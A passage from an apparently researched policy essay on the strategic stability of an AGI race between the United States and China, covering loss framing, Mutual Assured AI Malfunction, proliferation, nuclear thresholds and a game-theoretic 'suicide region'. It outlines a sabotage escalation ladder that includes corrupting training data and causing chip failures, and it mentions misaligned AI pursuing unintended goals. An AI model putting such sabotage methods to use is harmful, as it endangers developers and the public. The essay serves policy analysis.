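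The theory also depends on what a government counts as a loss. Japan's leaders treated withdrawal from China as an intolerable loss, although Japan had conquered much of the country only a few years earlier. A government that has got used to being second may stop measuring losses against its old position. Researchers can often identify this reference point only after they know what the government did, which makes the theory easy to fit to past decisions but hard to use to predict new ones. In the experiments, individuals made choices about imaginary money, so the results may not apply to cabinets deciding whether to go to war.

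### Perceived and real AGI power

A laggard would have to choose between accepting decline and escalating before it knew what AGI could do. Mueller argues that stability depends less on AGI's real power than on what leaders believe about it. Even if Fearon is right that AGI can't overcome a secure arsenal, a frightened government might attack because it believed the opposite. A dangerous lead might also provoke no reaction if the laggard's leaders didn't recognise it.

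Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could keep the peace for a while. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

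RAND exercises give some support to Mueller's emphasis on belief. In *Infinite Potential*, people playing senior American officials learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Across six runs, those who believed the first state to get AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The players were reacting to a fictional briefing, so the exercise can't show how a real government would behave.

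Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He admits that Washington has little control over such claims, because AI companies have strong reasons to attract investment with bold ones. If an American official promised voters "dominance," Chinese leaders would hear it too. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be less afraid than Americans assume, because they may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

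Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, states would have reason to race for it, but a rival that understood this would also have good reason to attack before it was finished. The rival might think that a limited strike on data centres and chip factories would not escalate. If nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, the advantage is not decisive, and both the case for racing and the case for attacking are weaker.

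### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage would be the trailing state's most direct way to slow the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. They consider this the default situation between AI superpowers, because such projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect.

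One proposed escalation ladder begins with spying on AI developers. Next comes covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might not realise what had happened. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre deep enough to protect it from missiles could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

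Hendrycks and colleagues compare deterrence by sabotage to mutual assured destruction, but sabotage may be a weaker threat. Nuclear threats deter because the victim could not bear an attack, whereas sabotage might delay a project by only months, and the leading state could decide that racing is worth the delay. The lagging state would also have to know when to act, because attacking too early would provoke the leader for little benefit, and attacking too late would be useless.

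Critics, including the analysts Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis, doubt that governments would have enough foresight to take aggressive measures. An AI Frontiers article defending the proposal replies that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology. This is a good answer for less severe measures, such as spying and cyberattacks. But a national leader would have to order a missile strike on another nuclear power, and the routine work of a cyber command is little evidence of whether they would.

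The historical record also suggests that states show restraint at the highest levels of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The countries whose nuclear facilities other states have bombed, such as Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, had no nuclear weapons. Missile strikes on a nuclear-armed state's data centres are still conceivable, since India hit military bases in Pakistan in 2025, though Pakistan hit back.

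A state losing the race would have less to lose than the leader from an exchange of sabotage. Mueller notes that it might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. Threatening to wreck those projects in return might therefore not deter it, and a harsher threat would be less believable if the original attack was small or deniable. For these reasons, covert sabotage seems the most likely form of escalation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result in a simple game between the United States and China, in which the stable outcome is for both to commit sabotage if they play only once. Adding shared dangers to the game, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, can make cooperation possible.

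Hendrycks and colleagues want states to limit escalation in any such conflict. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack means, and allowing inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary commercial AI by mistake. These measures would require considerable cooperation between governments that were threatening each other's most valuable industry.

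### Territory, proliferation and a lower nuclear threshold

Besides sabotaging the leader, a laggard could try to secure what it wanted before the leader became too strong. If China expected American forces to become unbeatable around Taiwan in five years, it would have a reason to invade sooner. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would damage the leader's AI industry even if nobody captured a working factory. It would hurt the laggard's industry too, to the extent that it still bought those chips.

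If the laggard seized territory, the leader would have to compel it to withdraw, which is harder than deterring the seizure. Pakistan tried this at Kargil and failed, so a laggard would probably do better to seize territory that the leader could recover only by attacking the laggard's mainland. But such territory would also be more valuable, giving the leader more reason to fight for it.

Helping other countries to get nuclear weapons would take longer, but the effect might last. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Kroenig argues that states tend to give such help to countries that share an enemy with them, and that nuclear proliferation hurts the states most able to project power. An AGI leader that could intervene almost anywhere would be such a state. Each smaller opponent that acquired a secure arsenal would be another government the leader could not safely overthrow. But the laggard could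 not take the weapons back if a government it had helped turned against it or lost control of them.

Finally, the lagging state could lower its own nuclear threshold by rewriting its doctrine, as Russia did in 2024, or by acquiring short-range nuclear weapons, as Pakistan did. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. These measures would not slow the leader's AI projects, but they could make it more cautious about using its advantages.

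A hair-trigger posture that added 0.5 per cent a year to the chance of nuclear war would add about 10 per cent over twenty years. In the illustrative sums above, that risk is far too high to accept for the sake of avoiding a loss of 0.4, but within the limit for rulers who fear losing everything. A government might still adopt such a posture over an ordinary rivalry, because a small yearly risk is easier to ignore than a single large one.

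### The "suicide region"

One influential fear about AGI is that coming second would mean total defeat. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes this in a model first circulated in December 2025. Two states race to deploy AGI, which may prove uncontrollable and ruin both. The ruin comes from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, and not from nuclear war.

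In the model, AGI is worth *V*, deploying it costs *I*, and it is safe with probability π. Ruin costs each state *D*, whoever caused it, and the state that comes second gets a share *S* of the benefits. The payoffs are:

- first state: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- second state: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. A state will therefore race once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], no matter how bad ruin would be. If it asked only whether deploying AGI was better than nobody having it, it would wait until *V* exceeded [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each state deploys AGI even though it expects to be worse off for doing so.

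Suppose, using invented values, that a state loses 1 by deploying AGI and 10 if ruin follows, and that AGI has an even chance of being safe. If the state that comes second gets nothing, each state deploys once AGI is worth 2, even though deployment is worthwhile only if AGI is worth more than 12.

Tan assumes that the loser's share, *S*, is close to zero because AGI would give the winner a strategic monopoly, meaning it could dominate the loser in every domain with no credible second strike to stop it. If nuclear deterrence survives, the loser keeps its government and home territory and has time to develop its own AGI, so its share is well above zero. The economic side of the assumption is also uncertain, since RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early AGI leads that reinforce themselves from those that bring only temporary gains.

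A larger share for the loser reduces the pressure to race but does not remove it. With the same values and a share of 30 per cent, each state would deploy once AGI was worth 5, although deployment would be worthwhile only above about 17. The suicide region disappears only when the loser's share reaches 45 per cent, and the worse ruin would be, the closer that share has to be to half. A nuclear arsenal could protect a country from conquest without securing it close to half the benefits of AGI, so it would provide only part of what is needed to prevent a reckless race.

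Whether deterrence survives matters much more for a decision to attack, as Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff shows. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike survives, so the cost of nuclear war counts only against striking and no longer cancels out. With the same costs and a one-in-ten chance of disarming the rival, a first strike would make sense only if the prize was worth 100. No prize would be large enough to justify striking a fully secure arsenal. A laggard that trusted its own deterrent would thus have good reason to avoid a nuclear war but might still rush out an unsafe AI.

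Tan expects the rush to be worst near the end of the race. If inspections showed that the leader was about to succeed, a laggard might deploy an unfinished system in what it considered self-defence. Monitoring would therefore reduce the pressure to rush early in the race but set off panic near the end, unless the leader had also agreed to share the benefits. By Tan's account, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that mutual restraint can be stable when the danger of misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. The RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the rival is already racing.

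### Resilience or vulnerability

RAND researchers have proposed ways to make the race less frightening without trying to stop it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster and preserve the country's options whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly recommends mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

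Resilience changes the figures in the second column of the table above. If dispersed data centres and spare capacity cut a saboteur's chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent, the nuclear risk that a desperate laggard would accept falls from 25 to 5 per cent. Being able to counter the leader's new weapons would also make coming second less harmful to a laggard.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states should agree not to fortify the largest AI projects, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, because even rumours of fortification could make a rival fear a bid for total dominance. Mueller replies in effect that protecting data centres gives a state little extra power to attack anyone. Who is right depends largely on whether the state that is behind trusts its nuclear deterrent. If it does, it can regard the leader's better-protected data centres as a commercial precaution,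 but if it expects the leader's AI to find its submarines, it will need above all to be able to destroy those data centres.

Offering the laggard a share of the gains would make decline easier to accept, but the commitment problem would weaken that promise too. Mueller suggests that rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well, and when agreements give neither side much reason to break them. A yearly supply of chips would meet the first condition, but it would also make the laggard dependent on the leader, which could later threaten to stop the supply.
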